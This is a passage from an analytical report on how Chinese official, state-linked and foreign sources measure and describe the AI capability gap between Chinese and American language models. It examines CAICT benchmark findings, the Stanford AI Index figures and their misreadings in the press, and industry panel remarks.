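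Officials also remained concerned about basic research. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Sci-tech Development Goals Outlined*, wrote that China had gone from a follower in technology to a major contributor to global innovation. Their evidence was national totals for patents and papers and a rise from 34th to 10th place in a UN agency's innovation index, so it concerned science as a whole. At the July briefing they were reporting on, Yin asked researchers to strengthen original innovation "from 0 to 1". He also asked them to work "from 1 to 0", that is, to start from a technology in which China faces a bottleneck and work back to the scientific principles it does not yet understand well enough. Miao had praised China for being good at going from 1 to N, but Yin was asking for the earlier steps, which produce a new kind of model or chip.

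On 17 July 2026, the day Kimi K3 came out in China, Xi spoke about AI again, this time to foreign guests at the World AI Conference. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026) begins with the American workshop that gave AI its name 70 years earlier. Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) summarizes the speech under the themes of openness, human control, respect for different cultures and global governance. The summary includes no claim that China leads and none of the weaknesses Xi had listed for the Politburo.

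## CAICT's own tests of Chinese and foreign models

CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a report on the state of the AI industry, draws on the institute's own tests. It found that China's leading language models were level with foreign ones in basic abilities but clearly behind in reasoning. This comparison, which included closed American models, was less flattering than Yin Hejun's statement two months later that China's open-source models were leading the world.

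### How Fangsheng works

CAICT calls its benchmark system Fangsheng (方升), or FactTesting in English. Fangsheng is also the name of a bronze vessel that the ancient state of Qin used as a standard measure of volume. The system has four parts: indicators that define which abilities to test, methods for putting the questions and marking the answers, datasets of questions, and software to run the tests. CAICT uses it to test language models, multimodal models, models that control robots, and agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser.

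CAICT also sorts abilities by how well today's models perform and how fast they are improving. It rates basic reasoning and in-depth research as strong and improving quickly. Models also follow instructions and handle many languages well, but these abilities are now improving more slowly. Planning is improving fast from a low level, while independent learning remains weak. CAICT does not separate Chinese large models from foreign ones in this classification.

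Work on Fangsheng began in 2024, according to Baidu Geek Talk's *What Do the Latest AIIA FactTesting Benchmarks Reveal About China's Large Language* (2025). By the time the results for the first quarter of 2025 came out, the testers had completed six rounds and tested more than 200 models. They presented those results at a meeting of the AIIA, an industry alliance that CAICT works through. By January 2026, Fangsheng had reached version 3.0.

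The Baidu Geek Talk article, from an account belonging to the search company Baidu, highlighted two Baidu models, Wenxin 4.5 and Wenxin X1, as leaders in basic abilities and reasoning. Companies that use a benchmark in their publicity have a reason to train for it. Neither model was among the nine that CAICT named in January 2026 as representative of the best language models.

Those nine were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 and Claude 4.5 from the United States, and DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3, Doubao-Seed-1.6, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.5 from China. The results run up to December 2025. The list is slightly unfair to China, because GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's newest model, while Zhipu had released GLM-4.5 in July and had since released GLM-4.6. But DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking were recent, so the models' age can't fully explain a clear gap.

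CAICT has also published what it describes as the first international standard for benchmarking large models, and a standards committee under the industry ministry is preparing a domestic one. Standards can make tests more consistent, but two laboratories that follow the same procedure can still choose questions that favour different models.

CAICT describes Fangsheng in one paragraph and a diagram. The paragraph omits the number of questions, their language and how much each ability counts towards the overall score. CAICT has good reason to keep the questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on them, but that reason does not apply to the weightings, which can change the result considerably. Suppose two countries' best models both score 90 for basic abilities, but 70 and 50 for reasoning. If the two abilities count equally, the overall scores are 80 and 70. If basic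 abilities make up four-fifths of the total, the scores are 86 and 82.

### Level in basics, behind in reasoning

CAICT's researchers wrote that leading Chinese language models were about equal to foreign ones in basic abilities (不相上下), but that there was an obvious gap in reasoning (差距明显). They called reasoning one of the main factors (主要影响因素之一) in the overall gap. Two charts trace the leading Chinese and foreign models over time, one for basic abilities and one for reasoning, but the text describes the gap only in words. The text gives exact figures on other subjects, reporting for instance that the average success rate of requests to DeepSeek-R1 on 11 Chinese platforms rose from 87.01 to 99.36 per cent between February and September 2025.

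CAICT's text gives no number, but its admission is more informative than Wang Zhigang's remark about OpenAI in 2023 or Xi's call to "face up to the gaps". CAICT had tested the models, and it named the most important ones and identified the ability in which the Chinese models were weaker. It also took for granted a gap in overall ability, which the ministers who spoke that March did not mention.

The finding appears on pages 46 and 47 but not in the preface. CAICT presented it as an example of how benchmarks can be useful. Its researchers argued that regular testing could give the government data for making and adjusting industrial policy, such as precise comparisons of Chinese and foreign models. An institute that wants officials to rely on its tests benefits from showing that they can detect a weakness, but a result that disappoints CAICT's own ministry is still more believable than praise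 would have been.

The claim of parity in basic abilities is less secure, because the best models could get similar scores if the questions were too easy to separate them. CAICT wrote that MMLU and GSM8K, two older tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, no longer cover the full range of what models can do. Fangsheng's questions on basic abilities may have the same limitation. CAICT also observed slow improvement in some of the strongest abilities, which is expected when scores approach the maximum but could also mean that progress has really slowed.

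CAICT also reported that the leading models' overall ability had risen by 30 per cent since the end of 2024. That figure covers Chinese and foreign models together, so it does not show whether the gap between them shrank. If one model's score rose by 30 per cent from 60 to 78 and another's from 50 to 65, the gap would grow from 10 points to 13.

Researchers outside the ministry, at an AI evaluation laboratory in the University of Hong Kong's business school, reached a similar result on reasoning. *中文语境下高阶人工智能模型推理能力评测报告* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 Chinese and American models released up to August 2025 on two kinds of problem in Chinese, those that combine text with images and those at the level of academic olympiads. GPT-5, set to reason before answering, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the olympiad problems. OpenAI's models also led on the problems with images, but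 ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro came close to the top. The researchers concluded that American models led overall in advanced reasoning and that Chinese models still needed to improve at complex reasoning.

The same laboratory had recently produced a very different ranking in *大语言模型推理能力榜* (2025), which tested reasoning with text alone, again in Chinese. Doubao 1.5 Pro came first overall and GPT-5 second, with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 also near the top. American models won both component tests, with OpenAI's o3 first in basic logic and Gemini 2.5 Flash first in reasoning about situations, so Doubao ranked first overall by doing well on both.

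Two differences between the studies probably matter. In the text-only ranking, the researchers ran Doubao in its thinking mode but GPT-5 in its automatic mode, in which the system decides whether a question needs lengthy reasoning. The olympiad problems were also harder. A Chinese model could therefore lead on ordinary reasoning problems in Chinese and still trail on the hardest ones. CAICT's term "reasoning" may cover both kinds of problem, and the size of the gap would depend on the mix.

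### A year after R1

DeepSeek-R1 was a reasoning model, and its results against o1 were the best evidence in early 2025 that China had nearly caught up. A year later, CAICT found that reasoning was the ability in which Chinese models were clearly behind. CAICT's researchers did not explain why, but other parts of their report suggest some reasons.

By December 2025 the American companies had moved on from o1, and CAICT was comparing Chinese models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It wrote that Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode showed potential for solving extremely complex problems.

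DeepSeek's method had also stopped being an advantage. According to CAICT, developers now use GRPO, an algorithm DeepSeek introduced, more than any other for reinforcement learning in large models. With GRPO, a model attempts the same problem several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

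GRPO saves computing power because it doesn't need a second model to estimate how well each attempt should score. But the model still has to attempt every problem several times, and each attempt can be thousands of words long. A company with ten times as many chips can therefore train on far more problems, including harder ones that the model rarely solves.

This casts some doubt on CCID's April 2025 memo about a "second path" that needed less computing power, because reasoning is the ability that path was supposed to improve.

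CAICT's finding does not show that China fell further behind during 2025. R1 and o1 were close on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but harder tests might have shown a larger difference at the time. The difference in scores may also have grown while Chinese models stayed the same number of months behind, because a four-month lag produces a larger difference when all models are improving faster. If correct, the finding does rule out the idea that R1 had settled the question of reasoning in China's favour.

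### Optimism elsewhere in CAICT's report

Other chapters are more favorable to Chinese models. In the chapter on open source, CAICT cited Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models, as evidence that Chinese models ranked firmly among the world's best (稳居全球前列), and said the open-source models of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot AI performed especially well. Like "first tier", "among the world's best" is compatible with a gap. But the chapter says that Chinese models had broken the monopoly of closed ones without mentioning that they reasoned less well.

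CAICT also praised DeepSeek for designing its algorithms, software and hardware together. Its researchers wrote that this had proved Chinese models had the potential for pioneering innovation even with limited resources. V3's low training cost is good evidence for that claim, which is carefully limited to "potential". In CAICT's own tests, R1 answered about as accurately on some Chinese chips as in DeepSeek's published results, which came from Nvidia's H800. That is useful for companies that want to run R1, but it does not show that the chips are as fast as the H800, or that anyone could train a frontier model on them.

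CAICT affirmed the scaling law in its December 2024 report, but in January 2026 its researchers wrote that scaling up models could hardly bring a qualitative change in the short term. They cited Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Ant Group's Ling-1T, which had all reached a trillion parameters without producing a leap like that of OpenAI's o1.

The observation is fair, but it is weak evidence against scaling, because scaling involves more than model size. By CAICT's own figures, Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 18 trillion tokens, or 554 per parameter, and Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion, or 36 per parameter. Alibaba made the model about 30 times larger but only doubled the training data. Many of the largest models, including DeepSeek-V3, also use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. And o1's leap came from training in reasoning and from longer thinking, so there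 was no particular reason to expect the same leap from greater size.

All three of CAICT's examples are also Chinese, so their results might reflect the limits of larger models in general or of the computing power available to Chinese companies. In its chapter on infrastructure, CAICT described American companies as acting on the belief that adding computing power is still worthwhile.

### Money and chips

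The comparisons in CAICT's report use several of the units that can make a gap look large or small.

| Subject | China | United States or abroad | How CAICT described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic abilities of language models | Leading Chinese models | Leading foreign models | About equal |
| Reasoning | Leading Chinese models | Leading foreign models | Obvious gap |
| Tokens processed per day, October 2025 | ByteDance's cloud service: 30 trillion | Google: 42 trillion | China in the world's first tier |
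| AI financing, first half of 2025 | $3.67 billion | $38.1 billion | A difference in order of magnitude |
| Largest computing clusters | No figure | xAI: 230,000 chips, with 550,000 more under construction | US companies moving towards a million chips |

The widest measured gap is in financing, where American AI companies raised more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. American financing had also grown by 43.6 per cent in a year. The funding ratio is close to the one in the investment figures that the state broadcaster's account Yuyuan Tantian cited in January 2025, so DeepSeek's success seems not to have narrowed the funding gap much. The figures cover financing deals, which would not normally include what Alibaba, ByteDance or Google spend out of their own revenue, so they reflect start-ups better than the whole industry.

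Start-ups that build models were in a worse position than the total suggests. Large models took 31 per cent of China's AI financing in 2023 and 66 per cent in 2024, but only 16 per cent of the $3.67 billion raised in the first half of 2025, or about $590 million for all Chinese model developers together. CAICT wrote that the share had "reached" 16 per cent, which suggests a rise, although the share had fallen steeply.

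Two of them, Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised $560 million and $620 million, John Liu reports for CNN in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Each listing raised roughly as much as the whole sector had in those six months. An investor told Liu that Chinese companies were hurrying to list because they were using up their cash.

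CAICT wrote that American companies were expanding their computing clusters, groups of chips that work together on tasks such as training a model, from a hundred thousand chips towards a million. Elon Musk's xAI had installed 230,000 Nvidia chips in its Colossus cluster and was building Colossus 2, which would start with 550,000 newer ones and become the world's first cluster to need a gigawatt of power. OpenAI planned to build 10 gigawatts of data centres with Nvidia's support, equivalent to four or five million chips. CAICT also listed the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India as planning gigawatt clusters, but did not mention a Chinese one.

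The Chinese systems it described were "supernodes" such as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which connect hundreds of processors so closely that they act as one computer. A supernode is a building block for a cluster, so its size is not comparable with that of Colossus and does not show how many chips Chinese companies have.

CAICT expected the power of the world's largest clusters to grow about 4.2-fold a year for three years, compared with about twofold a year since 2019. At the forecast rate, a one-gigawatt cluster would grow to about 74 gigawatts in three years, more than seven times OpenAI's entire plan. The forecast is probably too high. But CAICT evidently does not think that efficiency has made large clusters unnecessary, since it forecasts such growth and calls the process an arms race in computing power (算力军备竞赛).

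### What CAICT thinks is wrong with benchmarks

Later in the same document, CAICT's researchers criticised the kind of evidence behind the reasoning gap they had reported. They wrote that testing lagged behind the models and still mostly resembled a school exam, with little research on how models behave in changing, realistic conditions. Popular tests such as MMLU and AIME, a mathematics competition, measure general ability and reveal little about how useful a model is at work.

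They also admitted that developers cheat on rankings. A model trained on the test questions (data contamination) can repeat the answers without being able to solve similar problems. CAICT considered the detection methods immature. Some companies also enter another developer's model under their own name (套壳), which testers can detect only if the original developer has hidden a watermark in the model's output.

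Marking is another weakness. A computer can easily check the answer to a mathematics problem, but an essay or a research report needs a judge. Experts are expensive, and the language models that testers use instead have biases. Good questions are also expensive to produce, because people still have to check the ones that models write.

These problems could distort a comparison between China and the United States in either direction. Contamination favours whichever developer has trained on the test, and old public tests are the most exposed to it. Fangsheng's secret questions give it some protection, but CAICT doubts that anyone can detect contamination reliably, so it can't be sure its own results are free of it.

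CAICT's remedy was more and better testing. It welcomed harder benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, which has very difficult academic questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, which has realistic programming tasks. It also considered user votes on the LMArena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena) a very useful reference.

### "Twenty percent is already very optimistic"

On 10 January 2026 several of China's leading AI developers met in Beijing at AGI-Next, a conference hosted by Tsinghua University and Zhipu. A blogger published a Chinese transcript. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) contains an abridged translation, and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) is another English version of the panel discussion. The speakers knew their own models and budgets, but they represented themselves or their companies, so their words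 carry no official authority.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and a professor at Tsinghua, warned in his talk against taking pride in open-source models. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said some people might think that Chinese models had surpassed American ones, but "our gap might still be widening", because most American models were closed. He added, "We're playing in open source to make ourselves feel good." Geopolitechs translates the remark about the gap more mildly, saying it "may not have narrowed".

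Tang cited no test, and both versions are hedged. His argument is still a good one, and it applies directly to the claims about open-source models that Yin and the former minister Miao Wei made two months later. CAICT's finding supports his claim that there is a gap, but CAICT did not write that the gap was widening.

The panel's moderator, Li Guangmi, then asked how likely it was that a Chinese team would be the world's most advanced AI company in three to five years, and what would turn China from a follower into a leader. Lin Junyang (also known as Justin Lin), who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, called this "a dangerous question". When Li pressed him for a number, Lin said 20 per cent and added that even this was very optimistic.

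News reports altered the estimate in small ways. John Liu quoted Lin as saying "Below 20 percent". The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* described it as the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic. Business Today (2026), citing Bloomberg, described it as the chance of a Chinese company leapfrogging those two "through fundamental breakthroughs". Li's question does not include that condition in either English transcript. The condition matters because a Chinese company could also take the lead by applying known methods better than anyone else.

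Lin's 20 per cent was a forecast about first place, not a measure of the present gap. It is compatible with a very small gap, because a company that always stays three months behind will never lead, while one that is two years behind but improving faster might. The figure also doesn't show how good the second-best company would be.

To explain the number, Lin said that American computing power might be 10 to 100 times China's. OpenAI and others put a huge amount of it into research on the next generation of models, he said, while serving existing customers used up most of what Alibaba had. If he was right, the gap in computing power for research is wider than the gap in total chips. For example, a company that has a tenth of its rival's chips and needs four-fifths of them for customers has only a fiftieth of the rival's total left for research.

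Lin saw some advantage in scarcity because it forces engineers to fit algorithms and hardware together. But he regretted not having pushed Alibaba's chip designers harder. In 2021 they asked him what kind of model to expect in three years, the time they needed to produce a chip, and he did not dare commit to an answer. The same basic design, the Transformer, was still in use in 2026.

Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had joined the Chinese internet company Tencent, was more hopeful. He thought a Chinese leader in AI was quite likely, because Chinese teams quickly reproduce what others have shown is possible and often improve on it. He wanted more people to take risks on unproven ideas, and named the machines that print chips as a main bottleneck. But when Li asked which company was most likely to lead the next major change in method, Yao chose OpenAI.

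Like CAICT, Yao distrusted rankings, but his conclusion was that Chinese laboratories cared too much about them. He said Anthropic's Claude was among the most useful models even though it did not always score highest at programming. He also said that even a moderate gap between models can be expensive. If one model completes nine of an engineer's ten daily tasks correctly and another completes five, someone has to find and fix the weaker model's mistakes, so companies will pay a premium for the better one.

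Tang and Lin had little to gain commercially from talking down their own models, especially Tang, whose company had just listed its shares. But they did have a reason to stress their lack of resources. Tang asked the government to help free researchers like Lin from routine work, and Li closed the panel by appealing for more investment and computing power. *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (Du, 2026) reports a broader agreement among the speakers that the gap with the best closed American models remained wide and could grow.

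Companies made stronger claims when presenting their products. At the same conference, Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, said Kimi K2 had surpassed OpenAI on core benchmarks including Humanity's Last Exam, one of the harder tests that CAICT recommended. Later that month, Lin's own team released Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a closed reasoning model. According to Tech Newsday's *Alibaba unveils new contender in AI language model* (2026), Alibaba said the model matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in reasoning and beat them on some benchmarks. CAICT's results stopped in December, so they can't be used to check that claim.

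## Stanford's AI Index in Chinese official and state-linked writing

CAICT's text gave no figure for the reasoning gap its tests had found. Chinese writers who want a figure have often used Stanford University's annual AI Index. They repeatedly cite a gap of 0.3 per cent from the 2025 edition and one of 2.7 per cent from the 2026 edition. The first is a difference in scores on a single knowledge test, and the second is a difference in ratings based on users' votes. Several Chinese articles present one or the other as the overall gap between the two countries' best models.

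### Four tests in the 2025 edition

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* compares the best American and Chinese scores on four benchmarks at the end of 2023 and the end of 2024. The leads below are in percentage points, so a lead of 17.5 could mean that one model answers 80 per cent of the questions correctly and the other 62.5 per cent.

| Benchmark | What it tests | US lead, end of 2023 | US lead, end of 2024 | Part of the lead that disappeared |
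|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects, from the humanities to the sciences | 17.5 | 0.3 | 98% |
| MMMU | Expert-level questions in many subjects, combining text and images | 13.5 | 8.1 | 40% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 | 93% |
| HumanEval | Writing short computer programs | 31.6 | 3.7 | 88% |

Chinese models clearly improved a great deal in 2024, but benchmark saturation makes it hard to tell how much of the American lead disappeared. Stanford's researchers listed MMLU and HumanEval among the older benchmarks that had become saturated. MATH was nearly saturated, since OpenAI's o1 solved 94.8 per cent of its problems. Models still had room to improve on MMMU, the test on which the American lead shrank least. The best MMMU score of 2024, also from o1, was 78.2 per cent, below the human benchmark of 82.6 per cent.

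Saturation would produce this pattern, but so could Chinese models being weaker with images. MMMU is the only one of the four tests that uses images, and DeepSeek's V3, one of the strongest Chinese models of the time, worked only with text. Either way, a writer who quotes only MMLU leaves out MMMU, the test on which China was furthest behind.

The 0.3-point lead on MMLU is also too small to show which country was ahead. Stanford's researchers collected scores from leaderboards and company announcements, and assumed that the companies had reported them accurately. They noted that developers' own MMLU scores sometimes differ by as much as five points from those that academic researchers measure later.

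These comparisons stop at the end of 2024, before R1 was released, though V3 may have helped to narrow the gaps. Chinese readers learned of the figures in April 2025, when R1 was famous, and could easily have credited it with progress that Chinese developers had made earlier.

### How one test became the whole gap

On 10 April 2025 Huanqiu, the *Global Times* website, reported that the performance gap between Chinese and American models had "plunged" (骤降) from 17.5 per cent to 0.3 per cent. *斯坦福最新报告:中美AI大模型性能差距缩小 阿里AI贡献全球第三* (2025) names no benchmark, so a reader would naturally take the figures to describe performance in general. Much of the article concerns Alibaba, which had six models on Stanford's list of notable releases, compared with seven each for Google and OpenAI.

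Within a day, the same site carried a *Global Times* report by Ma Mengyang with the same two figures. Ma took them from the *South China Morning Post* and correctly attributed them to MMLU, as Huanqiu's copy of the article shows. The trade site Laoyaoba printed all four pairs of figures correctly. Accurate versions were therefore easy to find in Chinese, and a Chinese-language text of the Index was also circulating.

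A more elaborate error appeared six months later in a research series from Bank of China, a big state-owned bank. Xu Tianyi (2025), an analyst at the bank's wealth management arm, compared the two countries' AI industries in *中美人工智能赋能产业发展的现状、趋势及政策建议*. The paper ends with advice to the government, industry and companies, but no ministry backs its figures.

Citing Stanford, Xu wrote that the US–China gap on major benchmarks "such as MMLU and HumanEval" had shrunk from 17.5 per cent in 2023 to 0.3 per cent in 2024. Those figures apply only to MMLU. On HumanEval, a programming test, the American lead fell from 31.6 points to 3.7, so the remaining gap was about twelve times what Xu reported.

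The mistake probably began with the list of takeaways at the front of the Index, which gives MMLU and HumanEval as examples of benchmarks on which the difference shrank from "double digits" to "near parity". That is a fair description of both tests, but Xu, or someone whose summary Xu used, seems to have replaced it with exact figures from only one of them.

Xu also understated Chinese models' progress in programming. They narrowed the gap with US models by 27.9 points on HumanEval in a year, compared with 17.2 on MMLU. Because the error does not consistently favor China, carelessness explains it at least as well as propaganda does.

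In the next sentence, Xu said that the gap between the "TOP1 and TOP10" models had narrowed from 12 to 5 per cent, as though this were part of the US–China comparison. Stanford's researchers were comparing the first and tenth models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, whatever their country of origin, so the gap could shrink even if all ten were American.

Elsewhere in the paper, Xu was more sober about Chinese AI. Xu wrote that a shortage of computing chips was holding back model development, and placed the leading Chinese models at the second level of a scale that OpenAI devised. Models at that level can reason to some extent but usually handle one fairly simple step at a time. Xu also wrote that the United States still led in producing top models and making money from them.

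But Xu concluded that the real competition was between open and closed ecosystems, not over the performance of models such as OpenAI's and DeepSeek's. A gap of 0.3 per cent makes this conclusion look obvious, since companies with equally good models would compete mainly on price and for customers. The 8.1-point gap on MMMU would have made the conclusion harder to defend.

### What the 2.7 per cent measures

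A year later, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used a different measure. Its passage comparing the two countries' models relies only on the Arena leaderboard. Visitors to the Arena website put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer, and the site converts the votes into ratings. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rating, 1,503. The highest-rated Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference was 39 points, or 2.7 per cent of the Chinese model's rating.

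That last step is where the trouble starts. Arena's ratings work like those of chess players, and only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If the stronger model leads by *d* points, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating on a leaderboard would leave its predictions unchanged. It would change the percentage, as an example with two invented countries, Arden and Belmar, can show.

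| Arden's rating | Belmar's rating | Difference in points | "Gap" as a percentage | Arden's expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 1,363 | 37 | 2.7% | 55% |
| 2,400 | 2,363 | 37 | 1.6% | 55% |
| 400 | 363 | 37 | 10.2% | 55% |

The models are the same in every row, and so are the voters. Belmar's newspapers would presumably prefer the second row and its research ministry, at budget time, the third. (The claim of a 3 per cent gap that circulated in October 2026 also needs the question: 3 per cent of what?)

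The expected share of wins describes the result better. A 39-point lead means that users can be expected to prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to Dola-Seed in about 56 of every 100 comparisons. The lead is small, but it does not mean that the Chinese model can do 97.3 per cent of what the American one can.

Percentages on this scale make large differences look modest. In May 2023 GPT-4 led Vicuna-13B, the best open-weight model at the time, by 174 points, which Stanford's researchers give as 15.2 per cent. The rating formula implies that users would have preferred GPT-4 about 73 per cent of the time.

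A model with a narrow lead in votes can also have a wide lead on difficult work. Suppose that 80 of every 100 requests are so easy that both models answer them well, and the votes on those split 40 to 40. If Arden's model wins 55 of the 100 comparisons, it must have won 15 of the 20 hard ones. Belmar's model would then be as good as Arden's for most users but far worse for those with the hardest problems. Arena's overall ratings can't show whether something like this was happening in March 2026, but it would fit CAICT's finding that Chinese models were equal in basic abilities but behind in reasoning.

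Stanford HAI itself raises doubts about Arena. It cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argued that companies can gain an advantage by privately testing variants of a model, and that training on Arena-style conversations improves results on Arena-style tests. A high rating may therefore partly reflect adaptation to the leaderboard. American and Chinese companies can both do this, so it is unclear whether it would make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. Yet Stanford's researchers said in the same chapter that the gap between the countries had "effectively closed", a strong conclusion to base on one leaderboard.

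The AI Index's figures don't show the gap closing further after R1. In February 2025, R1 was 5 points, or 0.4 per cent, behind o1. Thirteen months later, the best Chinese model was 39 points behind the best American one. Stanford's researchers wrote that the gap had fluctuated in between, so these two dates don't establish a trend, but they do suggest that China came about as close as it ever had in the weeks after R1's release, and that most of the narrowing since 2023 was over by then.

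The 2025 and 2026 editions of the Index give different figures for the American lead in February 2025. The 2025 edition put it at 1.70 per cent, with a Google model rated 1,385 and DeepSeek's best model 1,362. The 2026 edition gives a smaller lead for that month, probably because it uses ratings that Arena has adjusted for voters' tendency to favour certain styles of presentation. Comparing the old figure for 2025 with the new one for 2026 would understate how much the lead had grown.

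Western readers of the Index made similar mistakes:

- Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* described the MMLU gap of 2023 as American models doing better "17.5% of the time". It was a difference in the share of correct answers.
- The Next Web (2026) set benchmark gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 points in 2023 beside the Arena figure for 2026, as if they belonged to one series. It also left out the 13.5 points on MMMU.
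- United Nations University reported that six companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, were within 25 points of each other on Arena. Stanford's researchers had written this of the top four, all of them American. Alibaba was 54 points behind the leader and DeepSeek 79.

### *China Daily* in April and August 2026

*China Daily* covered the new edition four days after its release. In *Report affirms China's AI rise*, Cheng (2026) wrote that China was catching up "despite a 23-fold US investment advantage", and called this a turning point that signalled the end of a long-assumed American lead. The article gives Anthropic's lead as "just 2.7 percent" and does not mention Arena or votes.

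Cheng had little need to exaggerate. *Inside the AI Index* (2026), Stanford HAI's own summary, says that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". Cheng also reported that American developers had produced more major models than Chinese developers in 2025, 50 to 30. The article leaves out the finding that the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from only 0.5 per cent in August 2024 to more than 3 per cent by March 2026. The best open-weight model was by then a Chinese one, Zhipu's GLM-5. This supports the science minister's claim that March that China led in open-source models, though such models had fallen further behind the frontier.

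Cheng's story relies heavily on the investment figure, because near-parity is more impressive if the United States spent 23 times as much. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, so the Chinese total must have been a little over $12 billion. Both totals cover only private money. *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University, one of China's leading universities, points to a footnote in the Index on Chinese government funds. These funds invested about $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, of which an estimated $184 billion went to AI.

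Spread evenly over 24 years, $184 billion is less than $8 billion a year. Adding that to the Chinese total would reduce the American advantage from 23-fold to about 14-fold. This estimate is rough because the funds probably spent more in later years, and nobody can be sure how well they spent it. The American advantage is still very large, but the 23-fold figure overstates the gap in total investment. A month earlier, the former industry minister Miao Wei had used a similar contrast in spending to argue that Chinese AI companies needed more finance, whereas Cheng used it to show how well they had done without more.

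Fudan's commentary treats the 2.7 per cent figure more carefully than *China Daily* does, naming the two models and stating that the figure is a difference in Arena scores. It also warns of a "measurement crisis", in which the best models get similar scores on saturated tests and companies disclose less and less about them. Even so, Fudan's researchers concluded that the two countries had reached comparable levels in frontier capabilities. In one passage they moved directly from counts of American and Chinese models in 2023 and 2024 to the Arena figure for 2026, as if all three measured the narrowing of the same gap.

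By August the label was gone again. Shen and Dong (2026) put the 2.7% figure in their Chinese headline, *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑*. Shen Yujing is an associate researcher at a think tank of Renmin University in Beijing, and Dong Jimeng was an intern there. *China Daily* had published the English original on 18 August as a signed opinion article.

In English, they wrote that the "comprehensive performance gap" between the leading models "stands at just 2.7 percent". Stanford's researchers had called it a difference between Arena ratings. By calling the gap "comprehensive" (综合), they presented a measure of users' preferences as a measure of general ability. They also used the present tense for ratings that were from March and out of date. By August, Moonshot AI had launched Kimi K3, and Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer models.

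In the Chinese version, Shen and Dong also take the 2.7 per cent difference as evidence that the two countries have entered the stage of "running alongside" (并跑), the middle rung of the official ladder. The English version has only "a phase of parallel technological progress", which few foreign readers would recognise as an official stage. Shen and Dong made this link themselves, as neither the Index nor the official texts define how small a difference in ratings has to be before a country moves up a rung.

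In their article, they argue for cooperation, calling on China and the United States to help developing countries, guard against the risks of AI and work together on climate and health. Parity suits that argument because it presents the two countries as joint leaders with a joint responsibility. A larger gap would contradict the headline without weakening the case for cooperation.

### The appeal of a foreign source

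A Chinese writer might call these objections quibbles and argue that, because an American university has no reason to flatter China, its report that the gap has closed deserves more trust than anything from a Chinese ministry or company. Huanqiu made a version of this argument in April 2025, when it called the Index one of the most objective and authoritative reports in the field.

This argument has some merit. According to Fudan University, the Index's steering committee includes experts from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, who are unlikely to invent Chinese successes. The Index also reports many results unfavourable to China, such as the MMMU gap. It is a better source for the scores than a Chinese developer's press release.

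But Chinese writers who cited the Index chose one benchmark out of four and added the word "comprehensive" themselves, so Stanford's reputation is no reason to trust either choice. Stanford's researchers also accept the scores that companies report, so a Chinese company's own test result can appear in the Index and then be cited in China as an American finding. The Index includes American companies' self-reported results too. Arena's votes avoid this problem, but they measure preferences.

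Americans may not always want to make China look weak. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, told Fox News that the United States was perhaps three to six months ahead in models. Fox Business, reporting the remark, also quoted his warning that America could "hobble" itself with excessive regulation. A close race helps that argument, though it would be unfair to attribute such a motive to Stanford's researchers. *China Daily* cited a similar estimate of three to six months, from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as an acknowledgement that the lead was shrinking.

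Other foreign measures were less favourable to China. Epoch AI, an American research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, and never by less than four. By contrast, Stanford's researchers, using Arena, wrote that the two countries had repeatedly traded the lead.

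Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, put the gap on top benchmarks at 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Its average over the previous 12 months was 10 to 15 per cent. Reading these figures as a continuation of Stanford's 2.7 per cent for March would wrongly suggest that the gap had more than tripled in two months, because Stanford and Bloomberg measure it differently. Shen and Dong, writing two months after Bloomberg's "record-low" 6 per cent, used Stanford's older, smaller figure.

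## Two 2026 assessments in the Party journal Qiushi

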